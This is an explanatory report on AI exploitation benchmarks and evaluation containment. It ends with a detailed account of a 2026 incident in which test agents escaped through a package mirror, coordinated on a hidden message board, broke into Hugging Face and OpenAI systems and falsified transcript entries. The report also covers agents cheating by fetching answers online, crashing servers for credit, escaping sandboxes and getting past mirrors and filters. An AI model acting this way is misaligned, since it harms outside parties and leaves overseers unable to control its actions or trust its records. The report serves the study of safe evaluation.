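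But the number of unsolved tasks has been falling quickly. In May, all the models together had solved 239, which left 659. Even allowing for the 29 tasks that the revision removed, models must have solved more than 400 of those before OpenAI made its count. That figure would be too high if OpenAI also counted flags captured through unintended flaws. Still, most of the tasks unsolved in May were probably solvable. OpenAI later built a test from what it called the "most difficult or impossible tasks" in ExploitGym, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra legitimately solved some of them.

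A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the flaw. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds and GLM-5.1 refused 23. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they judged the flaw impossible to exploit. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for the older Opus 4.6, and solved fewer than half as many tasks.

Human experts make the same mistake. ExploitBench's lead author, Seunghyun Lee, once discussed a plan for exploiting a particular V8 flaw with the person who wrote the original exploit, and they dismissed the plan as too complex. Mythos Preview later carried it out, and its exploit worked almost every time, while the public exploits depended on chance.

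Proving a task impossible would mean showing that the flaw can't give an attacker useful control in that build of the program. *ExploitGym* doesn't identify any such tasks, so the 78% ceiling is best treated as an estimate that will rise whenever a model solves one of the 198 unsolved tasks.

### Time, money and tools

The two-hour limit held back the strongest models. Mythos Preview ran out of time on 24% of tasks and GPT-5.5 on 36%. With six hours, Mythos Preview reached 204 successes, or 22.7%, and its total was still rising at the end. Opus 4.6 rose only from 15 successes at two hours to 16 at six.

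The same model's score can also differ between runs. Two hours into the six-hour run, Mythos Preview had solved 127 tasks, compared with 157 in the main experiment. It may have worked differently because it had more time, or the difference may be chance. If two models attempted each task only once, a gap of a few percentage points is weak evidence that one is better. The researchers expect more attempts to raise the scores.

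Lee and Brumley don't think a larger budget would have changed their main result. In their experiment, the publicly available models that failed to escape V8's heap sandbox stopped with widely varying numbers of their 300 turns unused, and each further step took roughly ten times as many turns as the last. They conclude that these models lacked the necessary reasoning. Their evidence supports this for the models they tested, but the turn limit has mattered more since. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5% score on the recent V8 flaws to the 300-turn limit and reports that Sol reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits.

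I think the two findings are consistent because extra time helps little if a model gives up early or has no promising idea, but a stronger model can use it to finish a long attack. A fixed time limit therefore underestimates the best models the most, and those are the models developers most need to assess accurately.

The cost of a successful run understates the cost of each success, because it leaves out the failed runs. GPT-5.5's successful ExploitGym runs cost about $23 each, but the average over all tasks, including failures, was about $35. The full run therefore cost about $31,000, or roughly $260 for each task solved. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview cost about $204 per attempt, or around $1,400 for each flaw it exploited in the main experiment. An attacker determined to get a browser exploit could afford far more attempts than either benchmark allows.

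Attackers can also combine models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved 186 ExploitGym tasks between them, 29 more than Mythos Preview solved alone. Both models solved 91 of the 186. One model's score is weak evidence of what a group with access to several could do.

Most of the ExploitGym models ran in their own developer's agent software, so it is hard to tell how much of a score comes from the model and how much from the software. GLM-5.1 ran in Claude Code, which was built for another company's models. *ExploitGym* states that Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions, although Cheng and colleagues say that all models received identical prompts. *ExploitGym* also acknowledges that its instructions may favour one model and that specialised exploitation tools might improve the results.

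Lee and Brumley tested how the harness and prompting affect scores. Their main experiment ran every model in the same simple harness, and they then repeated it with prompts added during the run. With these prompts, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside V8 on 22 flaws, up from 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended early with technical failures. When run in Codex, GPT-5.5 reached 20 at about a fifth of the usual cost.

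The paper argues that the choice of harness affects scores much less than the choice of model. GPT-5.5 needed the Codex harness to reach code execution on a single flaw, while Mythos Preview reached it on 18 with the simple harness. This is convincing evidence for Mythos Preview's lead, but not for the order of the models below it, which a different harness could easily reverse.

### Answers in the training data

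ExploitGym and ExploitBench use flaws that were already public. The precautions described earlier make it harder for a model to reuse a complete exploit, but it may still have learned how someone else approached the problem.

Memorisation is a particular concern for ExploitGym's kernel tasks, whose results the paper regards as especially revealing. Some of these tasks come from a Google programme that publishes working exploits and detailed write-ups. The judge is supposed to reject an attack that reproduces a public exploit, but it has to recognise one from the record of the attempt. That record may not show whether a model found the central idea itself or remembered it and worked out the rest.

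OpenAI reports that in ExploitBench, Astra was given the description and fix for one V8 flaw but failed to build a working exploit from it. Astra then recalled a different, already published V8 flaw and used that to reach code execution. This supports the earlier suspicion that an agent can earn credit in ExploitBench through a flaw other than the intended one. OpenAI says Astra's perfect score may be inflated for this reason.

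OpenAI therefore built the test with recent V8 flaws, all disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39%, down from 100% on the original benchmark. Not all of this drop should be attributed to memory. The new test requires code execution through the specified flaw, gives no credit for partial progress and includes official Chrome releases, and some of its flaws may not allow code execution. The original score also takes the best of five attempts, whereas the 39% appears to be an average over repeated attempts, since 39% of 20 flaws isn't a whole number.

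The test still gives good evidence of skill. Astra could not have learned these flaws in training, and it did much better than Sol even by the more generous 11.5% figure. Mythos Preview's success with the plan Lee had dismissed is similar evidence, because Lee knew of no public information about that technique. Public write-ups probably raise scores on older flaws by an unknown amount, but they can't account for the models' ability as a whole.

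### From known flaws to zero-days

Because these benchmarks give the model a flaw that somebody else found, a high score does not show that it can discover zero-days.

In some of the ExploitGym runs where the agent attacked through a flaw other than the intended one, it had decided that the intended flaw was useless and searched the program for others. It did this by reading the source code or, in a few cases, feeding the program random inputs. The researchers see this as evidence that models can discover flaws without being told about them. The evidence is somewhat weakened because the programs were old versions and the model may have already known some of their flaws.

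Tests on current software avoid this. During OpenAI's test with recent flaws, Astra found and used two zero-days. Another internal OpenAI test, Sandbox Bench, has 22 targets that resemble software in the company's own systems. All but one had flaws unknown to the software's makers. Astra succeeded on 10 targets and Sol on one.

Irregular's FrontierCyber results also show a large improvement on real systems. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, compared with Sol's 14%, 15% and 17%. Irregular grades the challenges by predicted difficulty, and the predictions seem poor, since both models did better on Hard than on Medium. Neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges.

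OpenAI also ran longer tests in which its experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra had web access and could use up to 64 subagents, which are additional copies working on parts of the task. Astra took 29 hours to find new flaws in a browser and combine them into a working attack. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual mitigations, and Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

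OpenAI concluded partly from these results that Astra had reached the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which safeguards a model needs. A model can reach that level by developing working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had placed Sol at a lower level, High. A perfect ExploitBench score alone would have been weak evidence for the higher rating, because the software flaws in the benchmark were so familiar.

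Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which seems to contradict OpenAI's account. But the two organisations used different targets and may mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI also gave Astra web access, while Irregular kept its tests off the public internet. The safest reading is that Astra can defeat some strong defences with enough time and help from subagents, and that nobody has shown how often it can do so.

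### From one exploit to an attack

A working exploit may be only one part of a complete attack. Reaching the top tier of ExploitBench is roughly equivalent to controlling one browser tab, and a browser normally has another sandbox around the tab to protect the rest of the computer. One of the zero-days that Astra exploited for Irregular was in a browser's JavaScript engine, and the test ran with that outer sandbox switched off. A complete attack would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

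Lee and Brumley list two further steps that ExploitBench doesn't grade. An attacker has to turn the exploit into something useful that can survive on the victim's machine without security software stopping it. The exploit also has to work when the attacker isn't sure which version the victim is running or how its memory is arranged. They warn against reading ExploitBench scores as success rates for real attacks. ExploitGym has no Windows, iOS or Android targets and gives no credit for serious outcomes other than running code, such as reading a victim's memory.

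Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests more of the attack, with ten scenarios in which a model must plan a long operation, carry it out and recover from mistakes. Astra succeeded on 59% of attempts and solved nine scenarios at least once, while Sol succeeded on 27%. In Irregular's tests of individual skills, Astra succeeded on every attempt at exploitation and at attacking simulated networks. It succeeded on only 52% of attempts at evading defences, close to Sol's 51%, so the large gains in exploitation did not carry over to avoiding detection.

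## Why are safeguards switched off, and why must the network then be closed?

GPT-5.5 solved 120 ExploitGym tasks with OpenAI's safety filters off. When the researchers turned the filters back on, it made no progress towards an exploit in any run. The model had the same skills both times, so the second result measures the filters. A developer who saw only that result would not know what the model could do for someone who got past the filters.

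### What a test with safeguards on measures

A developer can turn off the filters, also called classifiers, because they work outside the model, but the trained refusals stay in the model. *ExploitGym* relied on two programmes that lift the filters for approved security researchers, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The models could still refuse, as GPT-5.4 sometimes did, so a score with "safeguards off" may somewhat understate a model's full ability.

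The paper reports that OpenAI's filters blocked all of GPT-5.5's attempts. In 88.2% of runs, the filters stopped the agent before it had used a single tool. In the others, an average of 4.4 requests reached the model, and the agent used them to examine the target without starting on an exploit. Press reports say that the filters blocked 88% of attempts, but that figure is the share of runs stopped before any tool use.

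The experiment used the benchmark's default instructions, which openly ask for an exploit. Someone with bad intentions would probably ask less openly, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well the filters would block such requests.

Developers want to know what a model can do without safeguards, partly because filters can fail and partly because some customers have weaker ones. In an example OpenAI published, the default GPT-5.5 flagged a request to write an exploit for a known vulnerability, while the version for vetted security professionals handled the same request differently. Developers who tested only the default version would learn little about what those professionals, or anyone who stole one of their accounts, could get the model to do.

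The test results also help developers decide how strong the safeguards need to be. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that it runs ExploitGym without the classifiers to estimate the most a model could do, then uses the estimate to design safeguards for the released version. With the classifiers on, a low score could mean either a weak model that needs little protection or a very capable one whose classifiers worked during the test.

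Outside testers also switch off safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, says that disabling the developers' classifiers has been common practice in evaluations of the most advanced models.

### People outside the test

The classifiers also protect outsiders. If an agent in a released product began attacking a stranger's server, the classifiers would probably interrupt it. In a test without them, only the model's training and the test environment protect the stranger.

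The agent has to work out what belongs to the target it was told to attack. A simulated company has a plausible name and ordinary-looking servers, so a real company's server may look much the same to the agent. Someone outside the test might also have something that would help with the task, such as a password or software that the target depends on.

In July 2026, AISI gave agents open internet access while they attacked simulated networks, to make the test more realistic. AISI identified actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs, but found no evidence that they caused harm. A full benchmark involves hundreds of runs, so even something an agent rarely does is likely to happen at least once.

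### Answers that are already online

Internet access can also make scores unreliable, because the patch for a known vulnerability and an account of how somebody exploited it are often online. In early SEC-bench Pro runs, Codex downloaded the withheld fixes.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, searched its test records for the same behaviour. NIST reports that in at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench runs, the agent succeeded by finding a flag or a walkthrough online. GPT-5 did this three times and OpenAI's o3 once, and CAISI found no cases among the other models it tested.

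That effect is small, but other tests have found larger ones. NIST cites work in which Scale AI, another company that evaluates models, caught models looking up benchmark answers. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. NIST also cites researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who built impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that more capable models generally cheated more often. The Cybench figure is a minimum and comes from models that are now old, so it probably understates the problem for current ones.

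Irregular writes most of its challenges in-house because models tend to memorise the solutions to public ones. This also leaves much less for an agent to find on the web, but it does not protect other people's servers that the agent can reach.

The two problems can also combine. An agent that expects to find the answers on somebody's server has a reason to break into it.

### The test's own equipment

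The people running the test need protection too. The agent works near the harness, the grader, the services that supply software and the machines handling other runs. Some of these hold flags or passwords, and attacking one may be easier than solving the task.

Even without leaving the task, an agent may break equipment if that counts as success. When CAISI ran its own version of CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications, the agent earned credit in at least 4% of runs by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the flaw. A closed network wouldn't have prevented this, since the agent was allowed to contact that server.

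AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, from March 2026, introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which directly tests whether agents can get out of a sandbox. Its 18 scenarios range from simple configuration mistakes to multi-step attacks. When told to try, advanced models reliably escaped from sandboxes with common configuration mistakes. The largest models also solved some of the intermediate scenarios, and their success rates rose when they had more tokens. None solved the hardest, which AISI estimates would take an experienced professional one to two hours.

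Every successful escape in that work used a flaw that was already public, which suggests that a carefully configured and fully updated sandbox would have held those models. But while AISI was building the benchmark, a model found a way out that the designers hadn't intended, even though their job was to think about escapes. Models have since found zero-days in current software, so keeping a sandbox up to date is no longer enough.

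In April 2026, Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had escaped a sandbox during a test in which it was instructed to try.

### The layers of containment

Testers can supervise what an agent does or limit what it is able to do. Anthropic drew this distinction in May 2026 when describing the security of its own products, and it calls the limits "containment". In a wider sense, containment also includes monitoring and the ability to stop a run, because limits sometimes fail. Evaluators had publicly described most of these measures before July 2026.

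The innermost layer is usually a container, which gives a program its own files and settings but shares the host machine's kernel with everything else running there. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, this difference is why an agent in a virtual machine can't reach the host's files or processes. Docker's sandboxes for coding agents put each agent in a small virtual machine.

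The choice between a container and a virtual machine matters more for exploitation tests than for most others. On a Linux machine, the kernel isolates containers, so an agent that does well on ExploitGym's kernel tasks has much of the skill it would need to break out of one. ExploitGym runs its kernel targets in virtual machines but puts the agent in a Docker container. SandboxEscapeBench puts the container inside a hardened virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container still can't reach real systems.

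Network limits determine which other machines the sandbox can contact. The strictest setting blocks all of them. ExploitGym uses a proxy that allows connections to a few destinations so that agents can install software. Agents can also install software from a package mirror, an internal server that holds copies of packages, so that they never contact the public site.

OpenAI used mirrors in the environment where it ran ExploitGym. The design, which predates the July incident, gave each run its own container and controlled the network separately. Some workloads were supposed to have no internet access, while others could also read web pages through a centrally controlled shared cache. OpenAI says it was balancing security against usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

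Credentials need their own protection. If a password or access key inside the sandbox also works elsewhere, the agent can use it there without breaking out of the sandbox. The key for calling the model is one example. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, keeps such keys out of the sandbox. *Sandbox Network Isolation*, the current guide to METR's testing platform, explains that a trusted program outside the sandbox makes every call to the model.

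Testers also need a record of what happened. A harness normally logs each command the agent gives and the reply it gets, but one command can start a script that does many other things. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agent security, describes a sandbox that can also record the programs each command starts, the files it changes and the network connections it opens. The sandbox gives each task a temporary container so that nothing left behind by one task affects the next.

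A log protects outsiders only if someone reads it in time and can stop the run. In AISI's July test, the agents began acting out of scope on 25 July, but the first alert came on 28 July. Staff then ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI had no system for watching that evaluation while it ran, so it noticed the unusual traffic through its general security monitoring.

Published accounts of cyber tests often give little detail about these layers. *ExploitGym* covers the agents' network access in one paragraph, and Irregular's 2025 description of its testing platform doesn't mention network limits. A July 2026 review, *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, argues that anyone who claims an evaluation is secure should specify what the agent may attack, what network access and privileges it has, what testers record, when they stop a run and who responds if something goes wrong. This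 is reasonable because "we ran it in a sandbox" could describe anything from a single container to all of the layers above.

### Matching isolation to risk

Using every layer at full strength for every test would be slow and expensive, and would make some tests impossible. AISI therefore chooses the isolation separately for each evaluation. In August 2025, it released a set of free tools for this and a guide to choosing between them. The tools are add-ons to Inspect, AISI's widely used software for running model evaluations.

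AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes three add-ons. The first runs tests in Docker containers and is the easiest to start with. The second uses Kubernetes, which manages many containers, to simulate more complicated environments. The third uses Proxmox, which manages virtual machines, and AISI recommends it for high-risk evaluations. AISI has also helped CAISI, METR and Apollo Research, another evaluator, to adopt the tools.

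The guide separates isolation into three dimensions. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model has and whether it can run code. Host isolation stops the model from escaping into or damaging the machine that runs the sandbox. Network isolation controls what the model can contact, including the internet. The person accountable for an evaluation and its technical lead are supposed to weigh the risks case by case.

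A model needs no tools to answer questions about security, so a test that only asks such questions can have complete tooling isolation, and host and network isolation hardly matter. An agent in an exploitation benchmark needs to write and run programs, often for hours. Tooling isolation has to be loose for the benchmark to measure anything, so host and network isolation must be strict enough to compensate.

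AISI's July test shows why strong containment in one dimension can't make up for weak containment in another. The agents ran in virtual machines, and none tried to break out or attack AISI's systems. But the network was open, so this did not protect the strangers the agents contacted.

Isolation can be matched to risk only if the estimate of that risk is also up to date. When AISI released the toolkit, its main concern was that agents would damage infrastructure by accident, although it was already running tests of deliberate escape. AISI now says that open internet access was an acceptable risk with earlier models, but that it was too slow to revisit this judgement as models improved. It also saw no clear need to tell agents to leave outsiders alone, because the models had received alignment training. AISI has concluded that good containment should hold even if a model tests its boundaries.

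### No direct access and no path

An evaluator may say that an agent had no direct internet access. This is easy to mistake for a claim that the agent had no way to reach the internet. The difference is clear when the permitted connections are written out:

- sandbox → internet: blocked
- sandbox → package mirror → internet: both connections permitted

"No direct access" rules out the first line. The second is an indirect network path, a route to the internet through a permitted shared service. Both connections in it are needed, because the agent gets packages from the mirror, and the mirror uses the internet to fetch packages it doesn't yet have. This is safe as long as the mirror fetches only packages. But the mirror is itself a program, and if it has a flaw, an agent might be able to make it fetch or send something else, using the same skill that an exploitation benchmark tests.

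OpenAI's package service turned out to be such a path in July 2026. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that it was also the channel through which separate sandboxes could communicate.

Mirrors are only one example. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) advises evaluators to treat the agent as hostile and to map every component it can reach, including shared caches, the systems that start and schedule runs, and the logging system. Testers add logging to make a run safer, but a log server that accepts data from the sandbox is another program the agent can attack.

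The harness can also be part of an indirect path to the internet. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, which protects the harness from ordinary mistakes. But when a model runs on its developer's servers, the harness must be able to reach those servers. On METR's platform, the program that does this has open internet access. An agent that took control of that program would have the same access, however strict the sandbox's rules were. In 2025, AISI described an agent attacking Inspect itself as a possible future risk and said it was considering defences.

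Some tools bypass the sandbox by design. AISI's *Sandboxing*, a chapter of the Inspect manual, explains that turning off a container's network affects only programs inside that container. A web search tool that runs elsewhere keeps working, so an agent in a container with no network access could still look up a patch. At its strict isolation level, METR requires testers to give explicit permission before a model can use search tools run by its developer.

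According to the manual, Inspect creates a container with no network access if testers don't supply network settings. If they supply their own configuration, it replaces Inspect's settings completely, and Docker allows outgoing internet connections by default. A tester who writes a custom configuration to add a second machine can easily put the agent online by forgetting the line that turns off network access. METR's platform has a safer default for this case, since a sandbox gets no internet access until someone asks for it.

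Allowing traffic only to listed sites limits indirect routes but doesn't eliminate them, because the list doesn't control what a site does with the traffic it receives. METR warns that its network controls can't generally stop an agent from sending data to a permitted site, such as by uploading it to a public package index.

To remove the path through a mirror, testers must either fill the mirror in advance and then disconnect it from the internet, or install everything in the sandbox beforehand and do without a mirror. Inspect supports the second approach for machines with no outside connection. With either approach, someone has to predict what the agent will need, and an agent that lacks a tool may fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. This seems manageable for ExploitGym, since OpenAI's later runs were offline. Even in an offline run, the harness has to reach the model, so testers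 have to secure that connection separately.

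## How did an ExploitGym test reach Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym on several of its models without direct internet access. Some of the agents got online through flaws in OpenAI's internal package service, found exposed passwords and access keys, and used them to break into the production systems that run Hugging Face's live service. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July without knowing whose they were, and OpenAI found out a week later that they were its own.

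### How the agents found each other

OpenAI ran the package service on its own machines using Artifactory, a product of the software company JFrog. After the incident, OpenAI let Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who work for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' records. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that many research runs logged in to the service with the same credential, and that Artifactory isn't designed to hide one user's activity from another. Agents in separate sandboxes could see what the others were fetching and leave files for them to find.

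Agents started leaving files on the package service during training, well before the July tests. OpenAI dates the first stray file to 20 April. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on online documents the agent couldn't open. The agent tried to reach them through the package service, failed, and left a file behind. Four days later, another agent was missing a data file and left a note on the service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and added their own, until they were using the package service as a message board.

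On 26 May, agents reached the internet through the package service for the first time. At around the same time, an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. Also on 26 May, agents in an unrelated OpenAI research project, who could read web pages through the company's shared cache, created a repository on Hugging Face. They did so with access keys that Hugging Face users had exposed. OpenAI has found no connection between this and the July intrusion, which happened more than six weeks later.

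On 11 June, OpenAI began training the model that later led the attack. OpenAI trained this experimental model to be highly persistent and to work well with other agents, and had no plans to release it. Drawing on an OpenAI talk at the Black Hat security conference, Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the new model could benefit from messages that earlier models had left.

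### Two warnings before the break-in

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym tasks used a previously unknown flaw to get administrator control of the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were exchanging messages on the package service and using it to reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop, and it continued.

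OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. An exploitation test is supposed to produce attack traffic, which may have made the alert look less serious than it was. But the agents had attacked OpenAI's own package service, which was not one of their assigned targets.

The agents kept control of the service for another week. Late on 4 July, they used it so heavily that it stopped working. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found an administrator account and software that the agents had added. The responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement service that blocked the flaw and no longer gave research runs the shared credential. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

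These repairs fixed a flaw in the software but didn't address what the agents had been doing with it. The most important warning sign was the message board, which an internal team had seen in May and the responders to the June alert had also seen before the tests resumed. But OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

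### The break-in, 8 to 13 July

After the restart, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each a separate run of a model on one task. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt package service came online, agents got past the repairs and opened a public web page. Later that day, they set up a new message board on the service. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and some asked for material on Hugging Face that might help with their tests.

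On 9 July, agents took control of an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put online, and used it as a base for the rest of the attack. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* says that the customer had left the application open to anyone, without a login, and that the agents did not compromise Modal's own platform. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face puts the first administrator-level command on the outside machine at 04:01, while OpenAI first confirms such access at 11:34. Both companies worked from incomplete records, and the discrepancy doesn't affect the order of events.

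An agent found 14 working Hugging Face access keys in a public dataset on 10 July and posted them on the message board. The agents combined exposed credentials like these with flaws in Hugging Face's own software. At 04:38 on 11 July, an agent obtained confidential information from a production worker, a program that processes the datasets people upload. By 16:07, an agent was running its own commands on one of these workers. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator-level access in several of Hugging Face's clusters (groups of machines that work as one system).

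On 12 July, agents downloaded a private file of CyberGym material from a user's account. Early the next day, they copied four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. One agent also proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but no released software included it.

Hugging Face cut the agents' access on 13 July, and the last action it recovered was at 14:14 UTC. The attack had already slowed. Many of the runs had ended early on 12 July, including every run that Wijk and colleagues identified as a main coordinator. They don't know why these runs ended, but the damage might have been worse if the runs had continued.

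### How large the attack was, and which models took part

OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and gained complete control of at least one of the underlying machines. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) is the most detailed account from the victim's side. Its summary, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reports about 17,600 recovered actions from 9 to 13 July. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym.

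Dubach notes that the breach went beyond those five datasets. The agents also reached an internal database, service credentials and a stored file of secrets that held 136 keys. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 other attempts to access its stores of credentials and keys. The agents could change some of the company's systems, but it found no sign that they had altered any software it released.

About 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated on the main message board, according to Wijk and colleagues, and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, but they included more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. Some of these may have taken part only briefly.

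About 95% of the attacking agents ran the internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes the two models as comparable in scale. The research model carried out the main sequence of the break-in. Sol had a smaller part, but one Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face production worker before access controls stopped it going further, and others read rows from private datasets. Sol's involvement matters because OpenAI sells the model, although here it ran without classifiers and with other safeguards reduced. The 95% figure depends partly on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched, so it doesn't show that the research model was more inclined to attack.

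### Hugging Face's investigation

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI system, which uses a language model to sort through security alerts. The system connected several signals that together pointed to a break-in. The agents had done most of their work over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists several improvements, including an alert that reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed the company's reaction.

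The company closed the flaws that the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also reported the break-in to law enforcement. When it disclosed the break-in publicly on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used or who was running it. It advised users to replace their access keys as a precaution.

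To find out what the agents had done, Hugging Face had to examine more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading commercial models through paid services, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company. It estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days.

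The filters had therefore obstructed Hugging Face, while OpenAI had turned off its own filters for the agents that carried out the attack. Hugging Face advised other defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready on their own machines before an attack, but it did not treat the episode as an argument against safeguards on commercial models. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

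The METR and Redwood researchers had the same problem inside OpenAI. Its cyber filters interfered with their analysis of the attack until OpenAI gave them a version of Sol without the filters. Approved access can solve this, but a company under attack doesn't have time to wait for approval.

### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data. By then, OpenAI's agents had been reaching the internet for more than a week, and the ExploitGym tests were still running.

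At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity involving accounts for the package service. Agents were now attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's clusters.

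Nothing connected this to Hugging Face until 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in somebody else's account on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account in its own investigation. Willison identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. That day, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described an attack by an unidentified agent.

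OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. By then its staff had removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off the research containers' outbound network access. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, but on 29 July it found another version from the same family still running.

OpenAI also sent JFrog details of the flaws it had found in Artifactory. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, reports that the notes for a later release credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws that had been fixed. Other companies running Artifactory had been exposed to the same flaws, so they benefited from the fixes too.

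Schneier asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the main US computer-crime law, and compared the incident to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped onto the internet.

### Corrections to the first accounts

In its 21 July statement, OpenAI (2026) blamed Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which gave the impression that the second model was about to become a product. A week later, OpenAI explained in a seven-bullet update that the second model was an internal research prototype, never intended for release. Hugging Face had just published a reconstruction of the incident that ran to 23 printed pages, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

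The same update said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. The August report is consistent with this but adds that one of the models involved in the later attack on OpenAI's own systems came from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. OpenAI describes the model involved in the attack as distinct from Astra, with different final training, and did not intend to release it.

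OpenAI did not detect the Hugging Face break-in while it was happening, and needed Hugging Face's evidence to recognise it afterwards. Its statement on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally is only partly true. The alert on 19 July concerned the attack on OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI now says was not part of the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI first said that the agents were looking for the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face first described the five datasets as containing answers, but on 30 July it revised this to say only that the datasets appeared to be connected with the test.

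On 29 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the outside system the agents had used was tied to CyberGym, the project behind ExploitGym. According to Dubach, Hugging Face clarified the next day that an unknown third party had set up the system and labelled it CyberGym. ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in OpenAI's test, and the agents did not use their infrastructure.

Hugging Face also revised its account of how long the attack lasted. The whole campaign took about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for only about two and a half. The longer figure includes the time they spent on the outside application and searching for a way in.

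### What the outside investigators could check

The METR and Redwood investigation is the main outside check on what the agents did. OpenAI invited the three researchers for two days, then asked them back twice as it gathered more records. They spent six days at its offices between 29 July and 16 August and published their report on 26 August.

OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read were from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, on topics such as the models involved, their instructions and how they worked together. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach and OpenAI's own response were out of scope. The investigation therefore provides little independent evidence about the June alert, the decision to resume testing or the events of 19 July. For these, the public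 depends on OpenAI's account, in which the company admits several mistakes. OpenAI also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the researchers' report except the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cases they point out. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also say that the risk of discouraging other companies from allowing such investigations affected some of their choices in writing the report, but that they stand by its conclusions.

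The researchers couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model, which the company had locked away. They worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI chose the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion, then added a broader set after the researchers pointed out the limits of the first. The researchers estimate that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though every case the researchers found was a small and obvious test.

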